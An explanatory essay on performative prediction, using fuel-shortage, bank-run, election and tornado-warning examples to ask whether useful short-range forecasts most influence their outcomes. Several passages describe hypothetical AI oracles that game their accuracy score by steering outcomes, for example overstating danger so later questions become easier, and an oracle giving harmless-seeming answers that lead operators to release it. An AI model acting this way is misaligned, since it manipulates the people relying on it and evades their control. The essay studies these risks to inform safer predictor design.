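# Why useful short-horizon predictions are the ones most able to influence their outcomes

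## How can a prediction change the outcome it is scored on?

People usually judge a prediction by whether it comes true. This works less well for bank failures, elections, traffic jams and shortages than it does for eclipses, because the people involved can act on the prediction and affect the outcome it is scored on. A *performative prediction* is one that changes the probability of the outcome it is about. For example, when a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. When a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers take it and it becomes congested.

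Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry that predictions can change their outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. The popular name for the problem comes from sociology. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an imaginary solvent bank that failed in 1932 because its depositors believed a rumour that it was insolvent. In AI safety, Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions, can still affect the world through its answers. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning, with the term "performative" and a mathematical framework in which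 the data a model faces depend on the model that people deploy.

### A forecast about fuel

Suppose a city's residents trust a forecasting system. At noon it publishes the chance that most of the city's filling stations will run dry by eight in the evening. The stations normally have plenty of fuel, since most drivers have half a tank and no reason to stop. Today drivers read the forecast and decide to fill up while they can, and by four o'clock the stations are empty. The drivers' decision was reasonable, because filling up early is sensible if a shortage is coming.

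Whether this can happen depends on timing. The *prediction horizon* is the time from issuing a prediction to the event it is about, which here is eight hours. The *scoring window* is the time from issuing the prediction to when its score becomes final. If the city collects the stations' stock figures at nine the next morning, the window is twenty-one hours. The two are easy to confuse because a forecast normally cannot be scored before the event, so the window is at least as long as the horizon. The window can be shorter if the score uses a stand-in for the outcome. For example, if the city scored the forecast at two in the afternoon against the length of the queues, the window would be two hours, while the horizon would still be eight.

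*Reaction time* is how long a reader takes to act on the prediction, perhaps an hour in this case. *Effect lag* is how long that action takes to change the predicted outcome, say three hours of heavy buying before the tanks run dry. Together they take four hours, well within the eight hours available, so the drivers can empty the stations before the deadline. If the same forecast had come out at six in the evening, the rush would have begun at seven and the fuel would have run out at ten, too late to affect the outcome at eight.

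A prediction can also change how the outcome is measured. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, distinguish predictions that affect the thing itself from predictions that affect how people register it. Their example is a police force that sends extra patrols wherever software predicts a lot of crime. The patrols record offences that would otherwise have been missed, so the recorded crime rate rises even if people commit no more crime than before. In the fuel case, if the city counted dry stations from drivers' reports, an alarming forecast could prompt more reports even if drivers bought no extra fuel. The forecast can keep affecting the count after eight o'clock, until the score becomes final.

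### Marking forecasts so that honesty pays

A forecaster may have reasons to exaggerate or hedge. The standard remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability it really holds. The best-known one is squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

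Say the system believes the chance of a shortage is 30%. If it states 30%, its penalty will be 0.7² = 0.49 if the stations run dry and 0.3² = 0.09 if they don't. The average, weighted by how likely each case is, comes to 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Stating 50% would give 0.25 in either case. Stating 10% would give 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, which is also 0.25. In general, if *q* is the true probability and *p* the stated one, the expected penalty is

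*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Here it is 0.21, whatever the forecaster reports, as long as *q* doesn't change.

The founders of the subject knew about this proviso. The computer scientist John McCarthy published an early paper on such rules in 1956. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes one of the 1956 paper's assumptions, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event. This assumption is harmless for a weatherman but false for the noon fuel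 forecast, where *q* depends on *p*. Changing the stated number therefore changes the second term as well, and the guarantee of honesty no longer holds.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

A *self-fulfilling* prediction makes the predicted event more likely, and a *self-defeating* one makes it less likely. Merton's definition of self-fulfilling was stricter, requiring a false belief that causes behaviour which makes it true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, shows why it is better to define both terms by probabilities. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins fall in his favour, a chance of less than 0.1%. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had meant to stay at home turn out to vote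 for him because he seems to be winning. Jones's chance is now above 99.9%. The announcement did not guarantee his win, since Smith would still win if all ten coins fell the other way. A definition that required a guarantee would exclude this case and nearly every real one.

Whether a prediction makes its outcome more or less likely depends on who reads it and what they can do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon be back may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The fuel forecast could have either effect, because drivers who read it empty the stations, while a depot manager who reads it sends out tankers. In a real city both would read it, and the result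 would depend on whether the tankers arrived before the drivers and how much fuel they brought. People who ask for a warning generally hope it will help prevent what it predicts, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out about asking an AI system to identify future risks.

Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice than self-defeating ones, which look wrong afterwards and may lead somebody to ask why. When the stations run out of fuel, the noon forecast scores well, and nothing in the record shows that the fuel would have lasted if fewer drivers had filled up. King and Mertens call these errors without error signals, and a long run of them would look like an excellent track record.

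### Forecasts that stay correct after people have read them

Influence does not have to make a forecast wrong. Suppose the chance of a fuel shortage is 10% if nobody hears a forecast, and every percentage point the system states adds half a point to the true chance:

*q* = 0.10 + 0.5*p*.

The 0.5 is the *response strength*, α, which is how far the true probability moves within the scoring window for each unit the stated probability moves. If the system publishes 10%, the prediction it would have made privately, the true probability rises to 15%. If it publishes 15%, the true probability rises to 17.5%. If it publishes 20%, the true probability is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20, which is also 20%. This makes 20% a *fixed point*, a stated probability that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

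A prediction can be self-fulfilling without being a fixed point, although some authors use the terms interchangeably. If the system in this example announced a 60% chance of a shortage, the true chance would rise from 10% to 40%, which is still 20 percentage points below the forecast.

A fixed point exists whenever a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the response. Economists took up the question of existence in 1954 in reply to Morgenstern, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the answer as a drawing exercise. In a square with the stated probability along the bottom and the resulting true probability up the side, the diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, and each point where it does is a fixed point.

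Jumps do happen, though. Boeken and colleagues describe policy makers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%. In their simplified version, distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no published forecast can be correct. In an equivalent example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model repeatedly retrained on the latest outcomes alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

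A forecaster facing those policy makers could partly solve the problem by randomising, saying 49% on half of all occasions and 51% on the other half. Outbreaks would then follow half the time, matching the average forecast, even though each forecast determined its own outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves more generally that a suitable randomised predictor can match outcomes on average, even within chosen groups of cases, however abruptly people respond. It also proves that a predictor can pass such tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Agreement between forecasts and outcomes is therefore weaker evidence of a good forecaster when forecasts influence outcomes than it is for the weather.

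There can also be too many fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI states the probability *p* that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the figure to decide whether to take their money out, and the actual probability of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

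The part after the minus sign is zero when *p* is 10%, 60% or 90%, so a published forecast of any of those values is exactly right. The formula is invented, but it matches how one would expect nervous depositors to behave. A forecast of 50% produces a true chance of 47.6%, and an editor who kept revising the forecast to match the readers' latest response would move it down towards 10%. A forecast of 70% produces a true chance of 71.8%, and the revisions would climb towards 90%. The 60% forecast is correct but unstable, because even the smallest error would send the revisions towards 10% or 90%.

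A 10% chance of a bank run is much better for depositors than a 90% chance, but the AI would be equally honest and accurate in publishing either forecast. Requiring accuracy won't ensure that it publishes the 10% forecast, so anyone who wants the bank to survive needs another way to get that forecast. Squared error favours probabilities further from 50%, so it penalises both forecasts less than the 60% one.

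### What a short-sighted predictor leaves open

The same difficulty arises when people try to use a very capable AI system safely by having it only make predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues give the case for such a system, which is that it does not pursue its own goals in the world, so it could be safer than one that does and still be useful for many things. But if the system is rewarded for accuracy over a long series of questions, it has a reason to use today's answer to improve tomorrow's score. The fuel forecaster might overstate the danger on Monday so that every car in the city has a full tank by Tuesday, which would make the rest of the week very easy to predict.

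Safety researchers would therefore prefer a *myopic predictor*, a system whose choices depend only on its score for the current prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the matching reward scheme "episodic" and consider it crucial for one of their designs, in which the oracle may only pick from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. They worry that a system with a stake in later questions could give a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together led its operators to release it. They assume the system is arbitrarily intelligent and aims to escape, because a method that works in the worst case should also work in milder ones. With an episodic reward, the system gains nothing by using one answer to prepare for later ones, because any benefit would come too late to affect its current score.

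Myopia does nothing about influence on the current question. The noon forecast and the shortage at eight belong to the same question, and the drivers' reaction falls between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke see this in their own design. They picture an oracle that names the share which will do best over the coming week; investors read the answer and bid up the price, and the answer comes true. The worst questions for such an oracle, they write, are those where it can turn an unlikely possibility into a likely one just by naming it. (Their other design avoids this by rewarding only answers that nobody reads.)

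In the extreme case, a prediction amounts to an instruction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the safety of purely predictive AI, proposes a test along the lines of telling a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asking it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. Almost any feasible experiment the model names will be the one they run, so even a model that considers only this question can choose which experiment takes place.

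## Why would useful short-range predictions have the most influence?

A model that names tomorrow's experiment, and so causes it, is an extreme case. There is an argument for expecting a milder version of the same effect from ordinary forecasts, especially short-range ones that people find useful. It has five steps:

1. A prediction has decision value only if it changes what somebody does.
2. That person has to act before the event.
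3. If the event is near, the person has to act fast.
4. Fast acts on nearby events often reach the outcome before the score becomes final.
5. People choose to ask the questions whose answers they can act on.

If all five steps hold, the short-range predictions that people ask for and use will often change their own outcomes before anyone scores them. Steps 2 and 3 are close to truisms, since nobody can fill up ahead of a shortage that has already happened. The other three need support, and the conclusion depends most on step 4. Even if all five are true, they leave open whether short-range predictions have more influence than long-range ones.

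### What makes a forecast worth having

Step 1 comes from decision theory. The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from having an extra piece of information when making a decision. Information is therefore worth nothing to somebody who would make the same decision whatever the information was (Stanford teaching slide, *Value-of-Information*).

Suppose a driver is deciding whether to fill up at lunchtime. The detour would take £2 worth of time, and being caught without fuel would cost £15. The chance of a shortage is 10% on an average day, so without a forecast the driver skips the detour, at an expected cost of £1.50. Filling up becomes worthwhile once the chance passes 2/15, or about 13%. Now suppose a reliable forecast gives a 40% chance on one day in five and 2.5% on the other four. On the 40% days, the driver spends £2 to avoid an expected loss of £6, which saves £4.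 Averaged over all days, the forecast is worth 80p a day. A forecast that alternated between 8% and 12% could be just as reliable, but it would be worth nothing to this driver, because neither figure passes 13%.

This is why a more accurate forecast isn't always more useful. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) treats how well weather forecasts match observations as one kind of goodness and how much they benefit people who use them to make decisions as another. A scoring rule rewards the match with observations.

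The calculations above treat the chance of a shortage as fixed, which is reasonable for one driver, whose tank makes no difference to the city's supply. But other drivers have similar costs, and so similar thresholds. A forecast of 40% sends thousands of them to the pumps on the same afternoon, for the same reason that it was worth 80p to each of them. The Stanford slide's claim that free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off holds for a single driver with a private forecast, but not for a city where everybody reads the same one, because the drivers may end up in a shortage they would otherwise have escaped.

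King and Mertens restrict their account of self-fulfilling prophecies to "practical predictions", which people make because they have to choose an action and the best choice depends on what will happen. On their account, such a prediction affects its outcome only if somebody finds it credible, somebody uses it, and the outcome is sensitive to that use. Credibility may have little to do with evidence, since people may rely on a prediction because it is the only one they have or because their procedures require one. Step 1 guarantees that somebody uses the prediction, but people have to establish separately, for each kind of outcome, whether the outcome is sensitive to that use. For example, in an interview with Lawfare, the philosopher Carissa Véliz treats even a forecast of rain as advice to take an umbrella or postpone an event, but following that advice does not affect the rain.

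Step 5 is a tendency at best, because people also want predictions for reasons such as curiosity and entertainment. Harford (2024), in *What makes a good prophecy?*, recalls a conference where an audience member asked whether Harford's forecast would be as good as the previous keynote speaker's. That speaker, a prominent scientist, had warned of a deadly global pandemic in the autumn of 2019. Harford asked the audience member whether he had done anything differently as a result, already knowing that he hadn't. Step 5 is more likely to hold for someone like a fuel depot manager, who has tankers to send out this afternoon and a reason to ask what will happen this evening.

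Nothing so far shows that the useful predictions are short-range. The best support for that claim comes from *Valuing Predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017), which calculates how much accuracy is worth at each lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The decision-maker in its model tries to keep up with changing conditions and receives updated forecasts of every future period. Each adjustment has a cost that rises more than proportionally with the adjustment's size. The paper's example is the head of a disaster relief organisation who learns on Sunday that a hurricane may make landfall on Friday. She can start moving supplies at once, but she knows that better forecasts will arrive on Monday and Tuesday.

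When adjustment costs are low or decision-makers care little about the future, extra accuracy is worth most one period ahead and less at every longer lead time. For patient people with high adjustment costs, the most valuable lead time moves further out, although it often stays at only one or two periods. Millner and Heyen also look at 45 years of Atlantic hurricane forecasts. Errors shrank most at long lead times, but for many decision-makers the smaller gains at short and medium lead times account for most of the added value. In *Prediction*, the published version of the work, Millner and Heyen (2021) explain that short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones for people who can adjust along the way.

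A forecast can also be too short-range to be useful. Millner and Heyen quote infectious disease researchers who say that early detection of cases gives very specific warnings but leaves little time to act on them. A perfect forecast that a station will run dry in four minutes doesn't help a driver who is ten minutes away. Forecasts are most useful at some range longer than the time it takes to act, and that range may still be short.

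Millner and Heyen's results support the view that useful predictions tend to be short-range. But they assume throughout that the decision-maker cannot affect the conditions being forecast, so their results provide no evidence that those predictions influence their outcomes.

### How much influence fits into the window

A forecast can influence its own score only if reaction time plus effect lag is shorter than the scoring window. In the earlier example, every driver reacted after exactly one hour, but real drivers would hear the news at different times and put off the trip for different reasons. So suppose that some drivers are responsive, meaning that the forecast will eventually lead them to fill up. In each half hour, 10% of the responsive drivers who haven't yet filled up do so. Each purchase takes one hour to affect the chance of a shortage. This is shorter than the three hours used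 earlier because that was the time for the tanks to run dry, and the chance starts changing before then. Once every responsive driver has filled up, the response strength is 0.5, as before. The city scores each forecast at the time of the predicted event, so the scoring window is as long as the forecast horizon.

With a two-hour window, only purchases in the first hour count. That is two half-hour steps, after which 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the responsive drivers have still not gone and 19% have. The response strength is 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.095. An eight-hour window leaves seven hours for purchases that count, which is fourteen steps. By then 77% have gone, and the response strength is about 0.386. In general, for a window of *W* hours,

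*α* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), where *n* = 2(*W* − 1).

If the window is an hour or less, *α* is zero, because no purchase can show up in time. If the chance of a shortage without any forecast is 10% for every window, a published forecast has to be 11% for the two-hour window and about 16% for the eight-hour one to still be correct after people have read it. This figure approaches 20% as the window grows.

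Early mathematical work on performative prediction mostly left out time. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that in the standard set-up, people respond to a new model and settle down after an unspecified time. The researchers expect traffic to settle within hours after navigation systems start recommending different routes, while loan applicants could take years to work out how to respond to a bank's new model.

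*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) adds the missing element of time by letting the population's next state depend on its present state as well as on the model. In one of the paper's examples, the population after each round combines a share 1 − *δ* carried over from the previous round with a share *δ* taken from the full response to the current model. The fuel model has this form, with *δ* = 0.1 and half-hour rounds, plus the one-hour lag. If *δ* is 1, everybody responds at once, as in the original framework of Perdomo and colleagues.

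In another example from Brown and colleagues, equal-sized groups receive the news at different rates, so the slower groups are still responding to an older model. Suppose the responsive drivers fall into five such groups, and one more group reacts in each half hour. Two groups would then have filled up in time to affect a two-hour forecast, giving a response strength of 0.2, twice the earlier figure. By eight hours, all five would have filled up, giving the full 0.5. These drivers have the same full response and the same effect lag as before, so the difference comes entirely from how their reactions spread out over time, which an average reaction time would not show.

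People can also react only partially. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) assume that only some agents become aware of the current model in each round, and that those agents move only part of the way towards their best response. Their example is a loan applicant who needs months to build up a credit history. In the fuel case, some drivers would hear the forecast late and then buy only ten litres.

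Much of this work is about where the population ends up. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (2022), for instance, looks for the decision that does best once the response has settled. A scoring window closes before then, so the score depends on how far the response has got by the time it closes. The published models suggest plausible shapes for the response over time but not its actual speed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded real responses by deploying a range of models, which would be expensive and might be unethical. The fuel model's rate of 10% per half hour was also invented rather than measured.

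### Every useful prediction, or most of them, or the best ones?

The five steps don't prove that every useful prediction influences its outcome, and an example from King and Mertens helps to explain why. Three police captains receive daily predictions of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made essentially random. The first captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, and the extra crime they record makes the predictions appear to come true. The second rotates officers through the hotspots to share the hard work but keeps the same number on patrol, so recorded crime doesn't change. The third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, so they record less crime there and the predictions look wrong. The response strength is positive for the first captain, zero for the second and negative for the third, although all three have the same predictions. If the bug were fixed,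 the second captain would have useful predictions that didn't influence recorded crime.

It is more plausible that useful predictions have more influence *on average* than useless ones. A prediction that nobody uses has no influence, and people tend to stop using predictions that don't help them. But this depends on people being able to tell whether a prediction helps, and the captain who sends extra officers can't, because her random predictions keep coming true.

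The five steps give very little support to the boldest claim, that the most useful predictions have the most influence. A prediction's usefulness is how much it benefits whoever uses it to decide, and its influence is how much it changes the probability of the outcome. A hospital that reads the fuel forecast and fills its emergency generator might gain more than ten thousand drivers combined, but it would barely affect the city's supply. The drivers gain 80p a day each and can empty the stations. The most useful predictions would have the most influence only if the people with the most at stake also had the most power over the outcome. That may be true of a central bank reading an inflation forecast, but it isn't true in general.

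### Being able to influence an outcome and gaining from it

The timing model describes how a forecast can affect its outcome, but not whether the forecaster gains anything from that effect. The analysts who supply the police captains with forecasts change the crime figures, but in King and Mertens's account, nobody intended this or even knew about it.

Whether an AI system chooses predictions for their effect on the outcome depends largely on how people train it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which none of its own predictions had any effect. On such data, reporting the probabilities it has estimated does as well as reporting whatever will score best. Once people start reading the answers, the two policies can produce different predictions. Suppose that both an 80% forecast and a 30% forecast would be correct if published.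 A system that maximises its score will choose 80%, because the outcome is then less uncertain, while a system that reports its estimates has no reason to prefer either. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the first policy, since it is simpler and calculating which answer would score best would bring no benefit in training.

That reason weakens if training continues on live results. In a forum exchange, *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*, one participant argues that training will not reward self-fulfilling predictions if nobody sees the predictions used for training before they resolve. Another replies that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that such predictions exist, even if its training had included none. The reply concerns what a model might understand, regardless of what its training rewards.

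In the fuel model, a window of an hour or less removes a system's ability to influence the outcome, but not any desire it has for a better score. The five steps are only about that ability, so they would hold just as well for a forecaster with no interest in its score.

### The trouble with longer windows

The fuel model also contains the most serious objection to the idea that short-range predictions have the most influence. The response strength grows with every half hour added to the window, and is four times as great at eight hours as at two. A longer window allows all the quick responses that a short one does, as well as slower ones. In two hours drivers can fill their tanks, in a week depots can change their orders, and in a few years a city can build more storage.

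A prediction's effects can also accumulate over repeated rounds. In one case from Brown and colleagues, each round's outcome is 1, plus a fraction *ε* of the previous outcome, plus the same fraction of the current prediction. If *ε* is 0.4, raising the prediction by one unit raises the outcome by 0.4 after one round. Publishing the higher prediction every round would eventually raise the outcome by 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

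Influence per hour doesn't support the claim either. Dividing the response strength by the length of the window gives about 0.048 for both two and eight hours, with a peak of 0.059 at four. Step 3 shows only that if a two-hour forecast is useful, somebody must be able to act on it within two hours, so at least part of the reaction is fast. This is a reason to expect useful short-range forecasts to have some influence, but not to expect them to have more than long-range ones.

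A defender of the argument might reply that short causal paths are less noisy, easier to foresee and easier to attribute to the prediction, and each of these claims is partly right.

Take noise. Over a longer period more things happen that have nothing to do with the forecast, such as a storm or a strike at the refinery. These make the outcome harder to predict, but they need not cancel what the forecast did. To cancel it, something has to undo the effect, as deliveries would in the fuel case. Suppose that in each half hour after a purchase has shown up, deliveries remove 5% of whatever remains of its effect. The response strength becomes 0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ, and the comparison looks quite different:

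| Scoring window | *α* without deliveries | *α* with deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.095 | 0.093 |
| 4 hours | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| 8 hours | 0.386 | 0.259 |
| 24 hours | 0.496 | 0.087 |
| 48 hours | 0.500 | 0.008 |

With deliveries, a forecast has the most influence when it looks about seven and a half hours ahead. A 24-hour forecast has slightly less influence than a two-hour one, and a 48-hour forecast has almost none. So the reply works against long horizons when effects fade, although even then influence is greatest at a medium range, not the shortest. The reply fails when effects last, since a bank that collapses after a run stays collapsed, and a rush for fuel that makes the evening news may bring out more drivers the next day.

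Millner and Heyen note that the errors of forecasting models compound over time, so long-run forecasts are almost always less reliable. A system trying to steer an outcome would face the same problem, because it would have to forecast the reaction to its own forecast. But it might not need much precision. Anybody can guess that an alarming fuel forecast will lead drivers to buy fuel, without knowing when each of them will go. Foresight of the reaction also matters only for deliberate steering, since drivers will empty the stations whether or not the forecaster expected it.

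A system that learns from its scores has to credit the effect to its prediction, which means connecting a number it published with a result that arrived later. Short windows help because results come in more often, but in the fuel model the effect can still be detected sooner with a longer window. The number of trials it takes to detect an effect grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect's size. Without deliveries, the eight-hour effect is about four times as large as the two-hour one, so a learner would need about a sixteenth as many scored forecasts to detect it. Two-hour windows produce results only four times as often. If the outcomes are equally noisy and each forecast counts as a separate trial, the learner would detect the eight-hour effect in about a quarter of the time, or about half the time with deliveries. The short window has a large advantage only over the full-day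 window with deliveries, where the learner would need roughly fourteen times as long to detect the effect as it would with the two-hour window.

A learner may not have to wait for the whole effect. Deploying a model once doesn't reveal the long-run response, so *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses recent rounds to estimate how far the population moves in response to the current model and how much of its previous state it keeps. Leaving aside the one-hour lag and the deliveries, the chance of a shortage keeps 0.9 of its previous value each half hour, and each unit of stated probability adds 0.05. The paper's formula then gives a long-run response of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which is the exact value. The method requires that the population's way of reacting stay the same and that forecasts have varied enough to reveal it. Designers can also build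 delayed reactions into a forecasting method from the start. *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) first estimates the delayed response that will arrive within the horizon, then uses that estimate to forecast the target.

Where nobody has built such a model, slow influence can be very hard to detect. King and Mertens describe an experiment by Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, published in 1968, in which children at an elementary school took an intelligence test that their teachers believed could identify future high achievers. The researchers picked about a fifth of the children at random and told the teachers to expect remarkable gains from them. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more on the same test than the others, although a later review cautions against overstating such effects. Rosenthal and Jacobson could trace the difference to the prediction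 only because they had chosen the children at random.

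## Which useful predictions leave their outcome alone?

People can act on a rain forecast without affecting the rain. If many useful predictions are like this, usefulness and influence are less closely linked than the five steps suggest. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two policymakers. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work, and the other faces a drought and wonders whether to invest in a rain dance. Both would benefit from a study of rain, but only the second needs to know what causes it.

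### Umbrellas and rain dances

Let *a* be how much of some action a person takes, *y* the outcome, and *π*(*a*, *y*) the payoff. A little more action changes the payoff by

d*π*/d*a* = ∂*π*/∂*a* + (∂*π*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*a*).

The first term is the action's direct effect on the person's payoff, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so this term depends on the rain, which is why a forecast helps. The second term is the action's effect on the payoff through changing the outcome. It contains ∂*y*/∂*a*, the action's influence on the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella. The rain dance in the example has no direct effect on the payoff, so its first term is zero and any benefit depends on whether dancing brings rain.

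Carrying an umbrella is a *preparing use* of a forecast, one that prepares someone for the outcome without changing it. An *altering use* is intended to change the outcome. In a pure preparing use, the first term accounts for all of the forecast's usefulness, and the second term, which represents the forecast's influence on the outcome, is zero.

### Three readers of the noon forecast

For a yes-or-no decision, the same split needs only subtraction. Let *c* be the cost of acting. Let *L*₀ be what a fuel shortage costs somebody who hasn't acted, and *L*₁ what it costs somebody who has. Let *q*₀ be the chance of a shortage if this person does nothing, and *q*₁ the chance if they act. The net gain from acting is

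(*L*₀ − *L*₁)*q*₀ + *L*₁(*q*₀ − *q*₁) − *c*.

The first part is the gain from being ready for a shortage, and the second is the gain from making one less likely.

Suppose the noon forecast gives a 40% chance of a shortage. A courier firm can hire electric vans for the evening, a fuel supplier can send an extra tanker, and a driver can fill up at the same cost as before. With some invented figures for the two firms, their gains look like this:

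| Reader's action | Cost of acting | Loss in a shortage, without and with the action | Chance of a shortage after acting | Gain from being ready | Gain from lowering the chance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier hires electric vans | £200 | £1,000, £0 | 40% | £400 | £0 | £200 |
| Supplier sends a tanker | £500 | £5,000, £5,000 | 10% | £0 | £1,500 | £1,000 |
| Driver fills up | £2 | £15, £0 | 40% | £6 | £0 | £4 |

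The courier firm is a counterexample to the idea that useful predictions influence their outcomes. It gains from the forecast, and the stations are almost as likely to run dry as before, because the only change is the small amount of diesel that the firm's vans no longer need.

The supplier gains only by changing the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues label the first term of their equation "prediction" and the second "causation", but the supplier needs a prediction too. Even if a tanker always removes three quarters of the risk, it is worth sending only when the chance of a shortage is above about 13%. The forecast's usefulness to the supplier and its influence come from the same term, so removing the influence would also make the forecast useless to the supplier.

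The 40% also has to mean different things to these two firms. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, distinguish a prediction that holds "whatever you do" from one that holds "unless you intervene". The courier can read the forecast the first way, but the supplier has to read it the second way. Standard statistical forecasts usually have a third meaning, which is what will happen if everybody proceeds as usual.

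Confusing these meanings can be deadly. In Zezulka and Genin's example, based on a study from Pittsburgh, a model learns from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than others. The pattern is real, but it arose because doctors had been admitting asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors admitted only the patients the model rated high-risk, they would send the asthmatics home, and more of them would die. The fuel supplier could make the same mistake. If its forecasting system had learned from years in which an extra tanker always went out on tight days, it would predict a low chance of a shortage on such a day. The supplier would then keep the tanker at the depot, and the stations would run dry. Zezulka and Genin accept that some problems are like the umbrella, and leave open how often people do harm by mistaking other problems for them.

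The driver's case looks just like the courier's in the table, but drivers' purchases add up. Suppose the stations hold 300,000 litres more than an ordinary afternoon uses, and each driver who fills up because of the forecast buys 30 litres. Ten thousand of these drivers will use up all the spare fuel. The forecast's influence is the total of their reactions, so you can't see it in any one driver's decision.

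### Warnings that cannot move the weather

Weather forecasts are the best counterexamples, because they are very useful and people cannot change the weather in response. Tornado warnings are about as short-range as a useful prediction can be. Their current lead time in the United States is about 15 minutes (Lynch, 2026, *Tornado-forecast system can increase warning lead times, study finds*), which gives people enough time to take shelter but not to protect much property.

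In *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes*, Cho and Kurdzo (2019) analysed deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1998 and 2017. After controlling for the tornado's strength, the number of people in its path, the share of them living in mobile homes, and the area's record of false alarms, they found that a warning reduced casualties by 55%. In the data from October 2007 onwards, when the National Weather Service had begun issuing warnings for smaller areas drawn around each storm, the estimate implies a reduction of about 43%.

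Forecasters didn't issue these warnings at random, so the warned tornadoes could have differed from the others in ways the regression missed. But forecasters warned of 98% of tornadoes in the second-strongest category and only 67% in the weakest, so if the regression didn't fully account for a tornado's strength, warnings would probably look less effective than they are.

There is much less evidence that longer lead times are better. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008) found that warnings for tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as the lead time rose to about 15 minutes. With longer lead times, there were more deaths than with no warning, but that result depends on only five tornadoes. Cho and Kurdzo could not establish a benefit from longer lead times in their data. The question matters more now that Warn-on-Forecast,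 a newer American system, can give up to two hours' notice. The National Weather Service began using it on a demonstration basis in 2025, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026).

A warning also has to persuade people to act. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes kill more people in places with a worse record of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

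Temperature forecasts allow a cleaner comparison because what people do after seeing them can change the risk of death but not the temperature. *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) matched records of all deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with day-ahead temperature forecasts, then compared days with the same temperature but different forecasts. More people died when the forecast had been too mild, and no fewer died when it had been too extreme. Halving the spread of forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year.

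This comparison works because the forecast does not affect the temperature. It would not work for the fuel forecast. If that forecast matched the outcome, the system might have been well informed, or the forecast might have caused the shortage, and the comparison would not separate the two cases.

In *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms*, Shrader, Thies and colleagues (2026) found that forecasts that underestimate the temperature are especially deadly on hot days. The median professional forecaster they surveyed expected errors to fall by about half by 2100, which would save around 2,000 lives a year even without further climate change. The estimate's main assumption is that no other deadly feature of the weather tends to accompany forecast errors. Earlier work tested this by controlling for many other weather variables, and the results held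 up.

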